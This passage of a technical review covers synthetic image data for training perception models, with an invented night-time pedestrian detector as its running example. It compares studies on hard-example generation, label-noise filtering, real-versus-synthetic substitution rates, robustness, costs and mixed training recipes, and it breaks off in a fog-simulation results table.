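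For the invented detector, ranking by scene and class may be too coarse. The list can include "pedestrian", but not "pedestrian more than half hidden", so the agent would have to infer the occlusion from the images. The tools also rejected one pedestrian because the chosen position overlapped an existing object. Rules against overlap like this could make it hard to place a pedestrian behind a van.

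### Deliberate Practice

DriveDreamer-RSI chooses a target, and an image editor then produces the image. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues at Meta (2025) instead built the feedback into the generator. They trained image classifiers entirely on generated images. Whenever accuracy on real validation images stopped improving, a diffusion model made a new batch of images that were hard for the current classifier, and training continued on the old and new images together.

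Hard here means high entropy, the measure of uncertainty used in active learning, now summed over all classes: H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the classifier's probability for class k. At each denoising step, the diffusion model's output ε gives the direction in which to change the noisy image xₜ so that it looks more like class y. Deliberate Practice adds a second direction:

ε(xₜ, y) + ω × ∇H(f(x̂₀)).

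Here x̂₀ is a rough estimate of the finished image, computed from the predicted noise, and f is the classifier. The gradient ∇H is the direction in which changing the noisy image raises the classifier's entropy fastest, and ω sets how strongly the gradient affects generation. When ω is 0, the diffusion model generates images as usual. In one example, early batches of school buses had odd colours, while later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints.

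The method needed far fewer images to reach similar accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it reached 54.1% accuracy with 6.5 million guided images and 200,000 training iterations. An earlier method needed 64 million images and 315,000 iterations to reach 54%. On a 100-class subset, the new method reached 74.3% with 1.9 million images and 100,000 iterations, compared with 73.3% from 6.5 million images and 635,000 iterations.

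Those earlier methods also used different training recipes, so the researchers' own comparison is cleaner. With equal numbers of images and iterations on the 100-class subset, accuracy was 61.6% with ω at 0 and 68.0% with ω at 0.05. The researchers had used the validation images to decide when to generate more data, so they also tested on about 127,000 real photographs not used at any point in training. Accuracy on these was 63.1% and 69.3%, so the gain did not depend on the validation images. Each guided image takes 1.8 times as long to make.

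The team also tested the ImageNet classifiers on images unlike the usual photographs:

| Training images | Usual test photographs | Newly collected photographs | Photographs chosen to be hard | Sketches | Art and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real | 82.6% | 70.9% | 29.4% | 32.5% | 44.6% |
| 64 million generated, earlier method | 54% | 46.0% | 9.4% | 32.4% | 52.5% |
| 9.1 million generated, Deliberate Practice | 55.1% | 49.3% | 13.4% | 36.0% | 57.2% |

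Classifiers trained on Deliberate Practice's images beat those trained on real images on sketches and art, by up to about 15 points on the smaller subset. The earlier method's images also beat real data on art, so much of the advantage there came from the generator. The classifier trained on real images was far better on all three kinds of photograph, and photographs are what a car's camera records.

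### Hard images and malformed ones

A classifier's predictions may have high entropy both for a good picture of an unusual bus and for an unrecognisable smear. Raising the guidance weight ω produces more of both kinds of image. Accuracy on the 100-class subset fell from 68.0% to 66.9% when ω rose from 0.05 to 0.07, and the researchers suspect that too much guidance selects "high-entropy but harmful outliers". In their mathematical argument for hard examples, they assume that every label is correct.

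Selecting images by the detector's errors also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images for the invented detector, each labelled with one pedestrian, but 50 of them contain nobody. The detector finds nobody in those 50, which counts as a miss because the label is wrong. It also misses 20% of the pedestrians in the other 950 images, or 190. If developers keep only the 240 images with a miss, the share of false labels rises from 5% to 21%.

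This gets worse as the detector improves. Once it misses only 5% of the visible figures, its errors include about 48 good images and the same 50 empty ones. More than half of the "hard" images then train it to detect people who aren't there. A loop that runs for several rounds therefore needs stricter label checks in the later rounds.

Entropy cannot separate mislabeled images from hard images with correct labels. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked classifiers during training on medical images. In one comparison, a skin photograph with a wrong label and a hard one with a correct label had almost the same entropy throughout. The two photographs differed in how often the classifier's prediction agreed with the label. The classifier usually learned to predict the correct labels but kept disagreeing with the wrong ones.

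Li and colleagues therefore total the entropy over all epochs, adding it when the prediction matches the label and subtracting it when it doesn't. Suppose two images both have entropies of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 over four epochs. If the prediction matches the first image's label from the second epoch onwards, that image scores −1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.4. If the prediction never matches the second image's label, that image scores −3.4 and is probably mislabelled.

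This works less well for cases that a model never learns. If a detector misses half-hidden pedestrians throughout training, its predictions keep conflicting with the correct labels, so such a filter could discard images the detector needs. People should check the flagged images before deleting any.

Checking the pixels avoids that problem but catches fewer faults. Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, rejected an edit unless at least 15% of the pixels in the edited area had changed noticeably. They also checked whether edits spilled outside the area or left a visible edge, and favoured varied images. These checks would catch a failed insertion, but not a pedestrian with three legs. The filtered sets gave a higher mAP than the unfiltered ones in only 7 of 18 comparisons.

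A safer option is to exclude the generated pixels from the training error. Röhrich, Gleißner and colleagues (2026), in *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest*, kept the regions of street photographs on which a segmentation model had high entropy and had a diffusion model repaint everything else. They then restored the original pixels in the kept regions and ignored the repainted parts when calculating the training error. A bus that is hard to segment, for example, appears in a new street with its true label. Mean IoU on Cityscapes rose from 69.6 with real data alone to 71.7 when they both restored the original pixels and ignored the repainted ones, but fell to 69.1 when they did neither.

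### Targeted against random generation

Röhrich and colleagues also tested whether the choice of region matters. They kept the rest of the method fixed and changed only the rule for which part of each photograph to preserve:

| Preserved region | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| No generated images | 69.6 |
| Classes with the lowest entropy | 70.1 |
| Randomly chosen classes | 70.6 |
| Classes with the highest entropy | 71.7 |

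Choosing by entropy produced roughly twice the gain of random choice. The differences are averages over five runs, which varied by less than half a point, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage came mainly from buses and trucks. On trains, random choice did better in the first round (59.9 against 57.1), but two more rounds of targeting raised the train score to 65.3.

Targeting did not help in Félix and colleagues' study. They started with 200 real images from each of six datasets and added 50, 100 or 200 edited ones. One method chose the objects to edit at random. Another favoured rare sizes, shapes and positions, and a more elaborate version multiplied that preference by a measure of the detector's weakness on each class:

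weakness = 0.5 × (1 − average precision) + 0.5 × confusion rate.

Random choice raised mAP by 2.9 points on average, the preference for rare objects by 2.4, and the version with detector feedback by 1.0. Results varied widely between runs, by more than 30 points on one dataset, so the order could easily change, but they give no evidence that the feedback helped.

In *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, Dobhal and Singh (2026) reached a similar result with much tighter controls. They used a model that outlines camouflaged animals, sorted 4,040 real images into 75 clusters, and measured the model's uncertainty on each cluster. They then generated 1,000 images, most of them for the most uncertain clusters. Over eight runs, this targeting beat random choice by 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only a gap above 0.0069 would have counted as real. The result didn't improve when they chose clusters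 by the model's true errors on the test set instead, which no developer would normally have.

A targeted batch favours certain clusters and is less evenly spread than a random one. Dobhal and Singh separated these two effects by keeping the same uneven budget but shuffling which clusters received the large shares. The shuffled batches differed from random ones about as much as the targeted batches did. Even a budget that favoured the clusters with the lowest uncertainty scored as well as the targeted one.

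They also found likely reasons for the failure. Only about a fifth of the variation in error lay between clusters, so most hard images were in clusters that were not especially hard on average. The generator painted new backgrounds around existing animals, so it could not produce new animal shapes or poses.

Other comparisons don't isolate the effect of targeting errors. *Active Generation for Image Classification* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) generated images resembling photographs that a classifier got wrong and reached 78.7% on ImageNet, compared with 76.6% for the same number of random images. The misclassified photographs came from a held-out part of the training data, which kept the final test separate. But only the targeted images borrowed features from real photographs. A version guided by randomly chosen photographs would have shown how much the errors mattered. *RailSyn* (2026)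 improved detectors of obstacles on railway tracks by up to 4.9 points over real data alone, but that gain combines the benefit of targeting with the benefit of having more images.

The evidence for targeting is stronger when developers select real images. In the HiBug2 experiments, Chen and colleagues added images from slices where the model performed poorly, then tested the models on separate data. Besides improving object detection, as reported earlier, the added images raised image classification accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while random images raised it to 81.7%. Because the images were real, they had no generation errors, though their labels could still be wrong.

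How precisely each method targets errors may explain some of the disagreement. Deliberate Practice steers every image separately, and Röhrich and colleagues choose regions within each photograph. Both beat random generation. Félix and colleagues divided their budget by class and broad object type, and Dobhal and Singh divided theirs by cluster. Groups this broad still include many easy cases. The studies also differ in task and generator, so this is only a plausible explanation.

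For the invented detector, this favours targeting people who are more than half hidden at night over targeting pedestrians in general. To check whether the targeting works, the developers could generate a second batch with the same number of people, spread just as unevenly but inserted into randomly chosen scenes. They would then train a detector on each batch for the same number of steps and compare the two on real night scenes that were not used to choose the targets.

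## Real and synthetic data compared under equal conditions

Many of the gains reported so far came with some other advantage, such as longer training. To find out whether synthetic images are as useful as real ones, an experiment has to hold five things equal:

| What to hold equal | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Number of added images | The larger set wins because of its size |
| Targeting | Synthetic images of the right objects compete with real images of everything |
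| Training steps | The model with more data also trains for longer |
| Tuning effort | One side gets the best of several recipes and the other gets the first |
| Real data behind the generator | One side benefits from real images that the other never sees |

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The Cosmos-Drive-Dreams generator had trained on about 20,000 hours of driving, while the lane detector used as the real-data baseline had trained on about 11 hours.

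### Searching the generator's own training data

In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) found a way to compare real and synthetic data under equal conditions. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B. This dataset was public and held two billion captioned images from the web. To get pictures of particular aircraft, for example, they both generated images with the model and searched LAION-2B for photographs of the same aircraft.

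For the synthetic set, a language model wrote captions for each class and Stable Diffusion generated images from them. For the real set, the researchers searched LAION for captions containing the class name or for images with similar CLIP embeddings, and removed copies of test images. From each set, they kept the 30% of images in each class that best matched the label according to CLIP. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the same pretrained CLIP network on each set. They evaluated each copy by linear probing, which means training one linear layer on top of the network with the benchmark's own labelled photographs.

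| Images used for fine-tuning | Aircraft recognition |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

With equal numbers of images, the retrieved photographs added 17.8 points and the generated ones 3.8. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones, or about 33 synthetic images per real image. Even at those sizes, without the extra layer, the model trained on photographs named the aircraft correctly 39.5% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on generated images.

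Generated images helped most on the aircraft task, but they never beat the same number of retrieved images on any of the five tasks. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, they lowered the accuracy of the network without the extra layer, while retrieved images did no harm on any task. Adding generated images to the full set of retrieved aircraft photographs also made the result worse.

The researchers chose between their two search methods using validation data, which made the tuning slightly uneven but is unlikely to explain a 14-point difference. The retrieved photographs helped by concentrating the training on the right subject, since they came from LAION-2B, which CLIP had already been trained on.

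To find out what was wrong with the generated images, Geng and colleagues added some noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion restore them. This gives a real photograph the generator's visual flaws while keeping most of its content. On aircraft, even a little of this treatment lowered accuracy, so the flaws matter. But models trained on photographs with strong flaws were still better than models trained on fully generated images, so the content matters too. This held even when the treatment damaged the engines and wheels, perhaps because the overall composition was still that of a real photograph. Fully generated images often had such details wrong, for example the engines of an Airbus A320. These details matter less to a detector that only has to find pedestrians, so the aircraft result probably overstates the gap for broad classes.

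### Can a generator add information?

There is a mathematical reason to expect retrieval to win. Let W be the facts about the world that a model needs to learn, D the generator's training data and S the images it produces. If the generator learned about the world only through D, the data processing inequality says that

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D),

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. If no photograph in D shows how headlamps light a person behind a van, the generator can only guess.

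However, the inequality limits the total information in S, not its usefulness to a model that trains on a limited number of images. A thousand generated pictures of the right aircraft can easily be more useful than a thousand random web images. This explains the puzzling earlier result in which a model trained on Stable Diffusion's images outperformed one trained on all of LAION-2B. Only the synthetic images targeted the test subjects. Retrieving real images of those subjects gives real data the same advantage.

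A generator may also recombine what it has learned. If its training data shows vans, dark streets and half-hidden people only in separate photographs, it could still draw all three together, producing a scene that a search of that data would not find. The new picture is still a guess, but it may be a good one. For the invented detector, this is the best argument for using a generator. Geng and colleagues suggest generating such missing combinations as the natural next step, but they did not test it.

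The other reply is that, in practice, a generator's training data may be private or too large to download, in which case nobody outside the company can search it. Developers can still search their own recordings and public images, which is a weaker version of the same test.

### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an old model, and newer ones draw far more convincing pictures. But the developers of FLUX and Qwen-Image have not released their training images, so an exact repeat of the retrieval test isn't possible with them. The closest substitute compares their images with an ordinary real dataset. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) did this for 13 generators and tested the resulting classifiers on real photographs and on new images from the same generator:

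| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| FLUX (dev) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest generator in the table, produced the best synthetic training data. Classifiers trained on FLUX and Qwen images learned their training task almost perfectly, but that task was easier than recognising real photographs, which suggests that each class looks too uniform in these images. Average precision fell in the same way, from 20.2 with real images to 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 with Qwen. For segmentation, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored slightly higher than real images (49.3 against 47.6), but Qwen scored only 12.6.

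The real photographs had an advantage here because they came from the same kind of collection as the test set. This advantage affects the first row but not the decline from older to newer generators.

This seems to contradict the camouflage experiment, in which Qwen's edits were the best training images, but there the editor started from real photographs and changed only what covered the vehicles. The viewpoint, background and vehicle still varied as they do in reality. Newer generators may therefore be better for editing real photographs but worse for replacing them.

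### A driving detector with equal training time

In driving, training time is the condition that researchers most often neglect to equalize. Many teams train a detector on synthetic video and then on real video, but compare it with one that skipped the synthetic stage and so trained for less time. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubled the real-only detector's epochs to match, which raised its mAP on nuScenes from 34.5 to 38.4. Five earlier methods that used synthetic data had reached only 35.4 to 38.1 with the same total number of epochs.

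Three of those five are poor comparisons. Their nuScenes detection scores were between 18 and 40, while the real-only detector scored 50.4, so they probably used a different detector or set-up. One of them also covered only vehicles. The other two, Panacea and SubjectDrive, are closer matches. Their mAP scores were 37.1 and 38.1, so their apparent benefit disappears once training time is equal.

Zeng and colleagues then tested their own method, Dream4Drive. It places a 3D model of an object in a recorded street, and a video generator redraws the scene for all six cameras with suitable shadows and reflections. They inserted one object from each of ten classes into seven scenes and took six frames from each video, which gave 420 frames to add to 28,130 real ones. With these added, mAP rose from 34.5 to 36.1 at the normal training length and from 38.4 to 38.7 at double that length.

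They repeated the test with larger images and included a version that simply pasted the 3D objects into the frames:

| Training length | Real only | With pasted objects | With Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

At the normal training length, Dream4Drive gained 4.6 points with only 420 frames, while plain pasting gained 4.0. Training twice as long on real images alone added 6.1 points. The fairest estimate of Dream4Drive's benefit is the 1.4 points it added over real data in the longer runs.

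Zeng and colleagues did not report repeated runs on the same data, so it is unclear how much of these gains could be due to chance. They tried three random choices of the seven scenes, which gave mAP figures within 0.2 of each other. The gain of 1.4 is well above that variation, but the gain of 0.3 with smaller images is not.

At the normal training length, average precision rose for all ten classes, by 2.4 to 5.7 points, even though each class appeared as an inserted object in only 42 frames. The inserted objects probably helped the detector learn faster from the real data, since 42 frames seem too few to teach it that much about any one class. When training was twice as long, the gain for pedestrians fell from 4.6 points to 0.4, and the gain for traffic cones disappeared.

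Using 35 synthetic scenes instead of seven lowered mAP at normal length from 40.7 to 39.7. Adding copies of the original 420 frames with altered weather or lighting raised it to 41.2. Inserting objects close to the car gave worse results than inserting them farther away (39.7 against 40.5), which Zeng and colleagues attribute to close objects blocking the view of others. Developers of the invented detector would want that kind of blocking, but the researchers tested on ordinary driving scenes and did not score partly hidden objects separately.

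### Noise, attacks and unusual settings

None of these comparisons measures robustness, which Geng and colleagues explicitly leave to future work. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues tested the robustness of "synthetic clones", models trained entirely on generated images, in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024). Their best-controlled comparison uses CLIP models that another team trained on 371 million real images, 371 million synthetic images, or a mixture totalling 371 million. For three of the measures below, the table gives accuracy under the difficult condition as a share of normal accuracy.

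| Measure | Real | Synthetic | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 66% | 55% | 66% |
| Share kept under corruptions | 52% | 31% | 52% |
| Share kept under attack | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Share kept in unusual settings | 61% | 54% | 61% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The clone was much weaker than the real-data model under corruptions and attacks, but only slightly worse on calibration error (how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy) and on photographs of objects in unusual settings, such as an aeroplane in a forest. With 64 million images, it did better than the real-data model in unusual settings (58% against 52%). The clones also tended to rely more on shape and less on texture.

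The robustness gap between models trained on real and generated images depends heavily on the kind of corruption. Singh and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on 1.2 million real photographs and the other on 1.2 million generated images. Under simulated fog, the model trained on photographs kept 73% of its accuracy and the other kept 54%. Under shot noise, the grain that appears in low light, they kept 70% and 12%. The researchers' explanation is that real photographs already contain noise and blur, while generated images are clean. This weakness is a problem for a night detector trained only on generated images, although adding realistic sensor noise to the images might partly correct it.

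The two ResNets may also have had different training recipes, since the one trained on real data came from a public library. Other comparisons in the study are less even. The synthetic clone SynCLR was trained on 600 million images, while two of the three real-data models it was compared with were trained on 1.2 million each. SynCLR still kept less accuracy under corruptions than one of those two (62% against 71%), but more than the other (51%).

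Generated images have worked better in adversarial training. This method makes new adversarial changes to the training images at each step and trains the model on the changed images. Siedel and colleagues report that all the top models for adversarial robustness on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used generated data. Adversarial training easily overfits small datasets, which probably explains why it benefits from extra images, even imperfect ones.

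For corruptions, the leading models relied on rule-based alterations alone. Siedel and colleagues' own experiments show how little generated images contribute by themselves. They kept the number of images per epoch fixed, so the generated images replaced real ones and did not lengthen the training. The table gives accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images:

| Other alterations | Without generated images | With generated images |
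|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 52.0% |
| Style transfer | 62.3% | 63.7% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9% | 67.1% |
| Both | 70.1% | 71.6% |

Generated images added 1.2 to 3.1 points, while the two alterations together added about 20. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that training images should resemble the corruption in the test, which clean generated images don't.

The full combination, with some further alterations and longer training, reached 74.9% on the standard set of 15 corruptions. The previous leader, NoisyMix, reached 72.8% when the researchers trained it for just as long. The best recipe therefore includes generated images, but as a small addition to rule-based alteration and style transfer.

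On TinyImageNet, the generated images alone raised accuracy on corrupted images from 24.6% to 33.7%. Their generator had trained on the full ImageNet collection, which breaks the fifth condition, so some of that gain may come from real photographs the classifier never saw.

### When synthetic training provably works

These results raise the question of what a synthetic dataset must contain for a model trained on it to work in reality. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, answer it for classifiers with two classes. They assume that the same rule labels real and synthetic images, so synthetic labels are as good as real ones and the remaining question is how well the synthetic images cover the real ones.

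Suppose that no kind of image is more than C times as common in reality as in the synthetic data. Then

extra error on real images ≤ C × extra error on synthetic images,

where "extra" means above the best possible classifier. For example, let half-hidden people at night make up 2% of real pedestrians but 0.5% of synthetic ones, so that C is 4. A model that misses all of them and nobody else has an error of 0.5% on the synthetic data and 2% in reality.

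If the generator never draws such people, no finite C exists. The same model then makes no errors on the synthetic images, and neither generating more images with this generator nor testing on them can reveal the problem. Odunlami and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the synthetic images are extremely close to the real ones on average. A guarantee is possible again if neither the model's output nor the true label can change abruptly between similar images. A correct answer on a synthetic image then also holds for real images near it, and only real images too far from any synthetic one remain at risk.

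To test whether current image generators cover the distribution of real images, researchers had a language model describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the descriptions to four generators. These included HunyuanImage 3.0 and FLUX.2, dated to September and November 2025 in *GenSyn10* (2026), an image benchmark. A classifier could tell the generated images from real photographs almost perfectly, so the generators probably do not cover the real distribution.

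The researchers then trained a deliberately bad model on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. In the most extreme case, its error rate was 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. Normal training would almost never produce such a model. Among 90 ordinary network designs trained only on synthetic images, those that made fewer errors on synthetic test images also tended to make fewer on real ones. With synthetic images from Qwen-Image, the error rate on synthetic images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error rate on real ones.

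A synthetic test can therefore help rank several models trained on the same generator's images. It can't rank the generators, because in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* the classifier with the second-highest score on synthetic images had the lowest score on real ones. It also can't show how well a model will perform in the real world, so Odunlami and colleagues advise validating on real data. They also recommend making synthetic sets much larger than real ones, since small synthetic sets gave very variable results in a simplified experiment.

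### How many synthetic images replace a real one

Geng and colleagues' rate of 33 comes from one task and one generator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, measured how the rate changes with the amount of data. Starting from a base set of real images, they added either more real images or synthetic ones and fitted curves to the resulting accuracy. In the "closed-set" version, the generator trains only on the base set, so it has no hidden supply of real images. For CIFAR-10, with a base of 5,000 images, the fitted formula is

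synthetic images / 5,000 = 0.88 × (2.53^(added real images / 5,000) − 1).

Matching 5,000 more real images takes 0.88 × 1.53 × 5,000, or about 6,700 synthetic ones. Matching 10,000 takes about 23,800. The researchers' other formulas give these substitution rates:

| Base set | Generator | Smaller addition | Larger addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | Trained on the base set only | 1.3 (for 5,000 real) | 2.4 (for 10,000 real) |
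| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet-100, 26,000 images | Trained on the base set only | 9.1 (for 13,000 real) | 33 (for 26,000 real) |
| ImageNet-100, 26,000 images | Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The rate rises in every row, but how fast it rises depends on the dataset and the generator. A small generator trained on the right data did better than Stable Diffusion on the simple CIFAR-10 images, but Stable Diffusion's training on outside data was a great advantage on the more varied ImageNet-100.

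These formulas are rough guides. Wang and colleagues conclude that synthetic images are always worth less than real ones, but their formula for 6,000 images of blood cells gives a rate of about 0.56, which would make synthetic images worth more. Either the formula fits poorly in that case or the conclusion is too strong.

The rate rises because later synthetic images mostly repeat the common variations covered by the first few thousand, while new real images continue to add unfamiliar cases. On ImageNet-100, the researchers measured how widely the images of each class spread in a network's features and found a spread of 2.09 for real images and 1.17 for closed-set synthetic ones.

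Simple alterations to real images can supply many of the same variations as generated images. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) trained four kinds of generator and four kinds of classifier on six datasets. For comparison, they added an equal number of cropped, rotated or recoloured real images instead of generated ones and trained for the same number of steps. The altered images achieved most of the largest gains seen with generated images, without the need to train a generator.

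They also prove that the gain from synthetic data can't exceed the gap between the classifier's error rate and the lowest possible for its type. If a classifier gets 8% of images wrong and the best of its type gets 5% wrong, synthetic data can improve it by at most 3 percentage points. Consistent with this limit, the most accurate classifier gained the least on the CIFAR datasets.

The rest of their theory weighs the benefit of a larger training set against the difference between real and generated images, but it can't predict the size of a gain because it includes every difference that is detectable in principle. Wang and colleagues' network distinguished real CIFAR-10 images from generated ones with over 98% accuracy, so by this measure the two are almost completely different. Generated images still improved their classifiers, so many of those differences must not matter for recognising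 objects.

### A cost example

A high substitution rate is acceptable if synthetic images are cheap enough. Suppose the developers of the invented detector need the improvement that 2,000 more real images would bring. All prices here are assumptions. A real image costs $6 to find and label, so the total is $12,000. A synthetic image costs $0.20, plus $4,000 to set up the generator and its checks. At a substitution rate of s, the synthetic option costs

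$4,000 + 2,000 × s × $0.20 = $4,000 + $400s.

Real and synthetic images both cost $12,000 when the rate s is 20. At a rate of 5, the synthetic images cost $6,000, half as much as the real ones. At Geng and colleagues' rate of 33, the synthetic images cost $17,200.

But the rate is not fixed. Suppose that each doubling of the real images adds 2 points of recall, and that the gains from synthetic images flatten sooner:

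| Gain in recall | Real images | Cost | Synthetic images | Cost | Substitution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 500 | $3,000 | 2,000 | $4,400 | 4 |
| 6 points | 1,000 | $6,000 | 6,000 | $5,200 | 6 |
| 8 points | 2,000 | $12,000 | 50,000 | $14,000 | 25 |

Synthetic images are cheaper than real ones only for medium-sized gains. The set-up cost makes them more expensive for small gains, and diminishing returns make them more expensive for large ones. If their gains levelled off at 7 points, no number of synthetic images would produce an 8-point gain, and the substitution rate for that target would be infinite.

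The last purchase of synthetic images was also worse value than the average rate suggests. Going from 6 to 8 points takes 1,000 more real images or 44,000 more synthetic ones, which is 44 synthetic images for each real one. Once the developers have paid for the set-up, another synthetic batch is worth buying only if fewer than $6 / $0.20 = 30 synthetic images replace one real image. They should therefore have stopped generating earlier, even though the average rate is only 25.

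The price of a real image affects the decision as much as the rate does. If the developers can find suitable frames in their own recordings and label them for $0.50 each, 2,000 frames cost $1,000, far less than setting up the generator. If they need every pixel labelled, which costs about $59 an image by the earlier estimate for ACDC, synthetic images stay cheaper up to a rate of 285.

The price of $0.20 for a synthetic image is plausible. Zeng and colleagues needed under three hours of processing and about five minutes of human work for their 420 frames, not counting the time spent building the system. At the $18 an hour assumed for AIDE, a ten-second check of each image adds $0.05. Skipping this check would make the images cheaper but let more false labels through.

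## Training on real and synthetic data together

When developers train a detector on both real and synthetic images of a hard condition, the same synthetic images can raise or lower its score, depending on the order of training, their share of each batch and the learning rate.

### Three training recipes

| Recipe | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mix throughout | The model trains on both kinds of image from start to finish | A large synthetic set crowds out the real images |
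| Synthetic first, real last | The model trains on synthetic images, then on real ones (fine-tuning) | Too little real training leaves synthetic biases in place, and too much erases the first stage |
| Real first, synthetic added | A model trained on real images continues on synthetic ones | The model loses some of what it learned from real images |

The images a model trains on last tend to influence it most, because no later training corrects the changes they cause. This is the main argument for training on synthetic images first and real images last. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) trained a car detector in this order, and it did better on KITTI than one trained on real images alone.

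Direct comparisons mostly favour the same order. In *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection*, that order beat mixing in 10 of 12 tests that used between 2.5% and 10% of the real training data. With plain cut-and-paste images and 2.5% of the real data, it scored 55.6 and mixing scored 34.8. With 10%, the scores were 56.3 and 51.1. The mixed version pooled all the images, so real ones probably made up a small part of each batch. Giving them a fixed share of each batch might have closed much of the gap.

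Vanherle and colleagues kept the total at 3,510 images and got an average precision of 83.7 with fine-tuning and 80.1 with mixing. But fine-tuning updated the whole network, while mixing updated only the last layers, which output the boxes and classes. In a separate test on synthetic images alone, updating the whole network instead of those layers raised average precision from 71.5 to 81.3. That 9.8-point gain is larger than the 3.6-point difference between fine-tuning and mixing, so the experiment doesn't show that the order mattered.

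On one large set of aerial images in *The Change You Want To Detect* (2025), mixing real and synthetic data worked better than fine-tuning a pretrained model on real images. The paper's explanation is that long fine-tuning made the model forget its earlier training and overfit the real images. A compromise is to train on mixed data first and then on real images only. *The Synthinel-1 dataset* (2020) reports that this last stage consistently helped a model that outlines buildings in aerial photographs. *Scaling Up Forest Vision with Synthetic Data* (2025) used 120 epochs of mixed training followed by 30 on real data, which matched the best earlier results.

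Adding synthetic images last is the riskiest order. The A-BDD rain experiment used this order, and the harshest altered sets lowered the score on real rain. Freezing the early layers so that synthetic images can't change them offers some protection, but it is unclear how much to freeze. When Vanherle and colleagues froze part of the network, average precision ranged from 71.5 to 80.8 and did not fall steadily as they froze more.

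### Settings that control the influence of synthetic images

#### Share per batch and loss weight

A model trains on small batches of images. If developers pool 1,000 real and 10,000 synthetic images, a batch of 16 contains about 1.5 real ones on average. Doubling the synthetic set reduces that to less than one. Developers can instead fix the share in every batch, for example at eight real and eight synthetic images, regardless of the size of each set. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) fixed it at half, and detection improved steadily as the synthetic set grew. Some of the harm that other studies attribute to too many synthetic images may therefore come from too few real images per batch. With a fixed share, though, the model sees each real image far more often than each synthetic one and may start to memorise it.

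*Gen2Det* (2023) instead makes some batches entirely synthetic, with a set probability. Simply pooling the two datasets had lowered its accuracy.

Developers can also weight the training error, or loss:

total loss = loss on real images + λ × loss on synthetic images.

If a batch has eight real and eight synthetic images, and each synthetic image is weighted by λ = 0.5, the synthetic images contribute 4 of the 12 units of weight. On average, this has the same effect as making a third of each batch synthetic. Weights are also useful when real and synthetic images have different kinds of labels. *Gen2Det*'s synthetic images had boxes but no object outlines, so it left out the outline loss for them.

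#### Normalisation statistics

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. During training, these layers calculate both from the current batch. Afterwards, they use averages stored during training, which may not suit real images.

A normalisation layer subtracts a feature's stored training average and divides by its stored standard deviation. Suppose a feature averages 4 on synthetic images and 2 on real ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. After training on synthetic images only, the layer turns a typical real value into (2 − 4) / 1 = −2, although later layers were trained on values around 0. *This dataset does not exist* (2019) corrects this by running unlabelled real images through the network and updating only the stored averages. For mixed training, *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023) used separate normalisation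 layers for real and synthetic images, which raised the accuracy of three classifiers by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

#### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In fine-tuning, a higher rate lets the real images overwrite more of the earlier training, including any biases from the synthetic data. Vanherle and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth of their original rate. In the Clear2Fog experiments, a rate ten times the original worked best.

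### Clear2Fog on simulated and real fog

Mohamed and Huang applied their fog simulator to 270,000 clear daytime images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large driving dataset. One version had a visibility of 150 m throughout. In the other, each scene had one of five visibilities between 50 and 300 m. They trained the detector Faster R-CNN on each version and on the clear originals, then measured mAP over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists:

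| Training images | Clear | Simulated fog, 150 m | Simulated fog, mixed | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Fog, 150 m | 29.3 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 6.3 |
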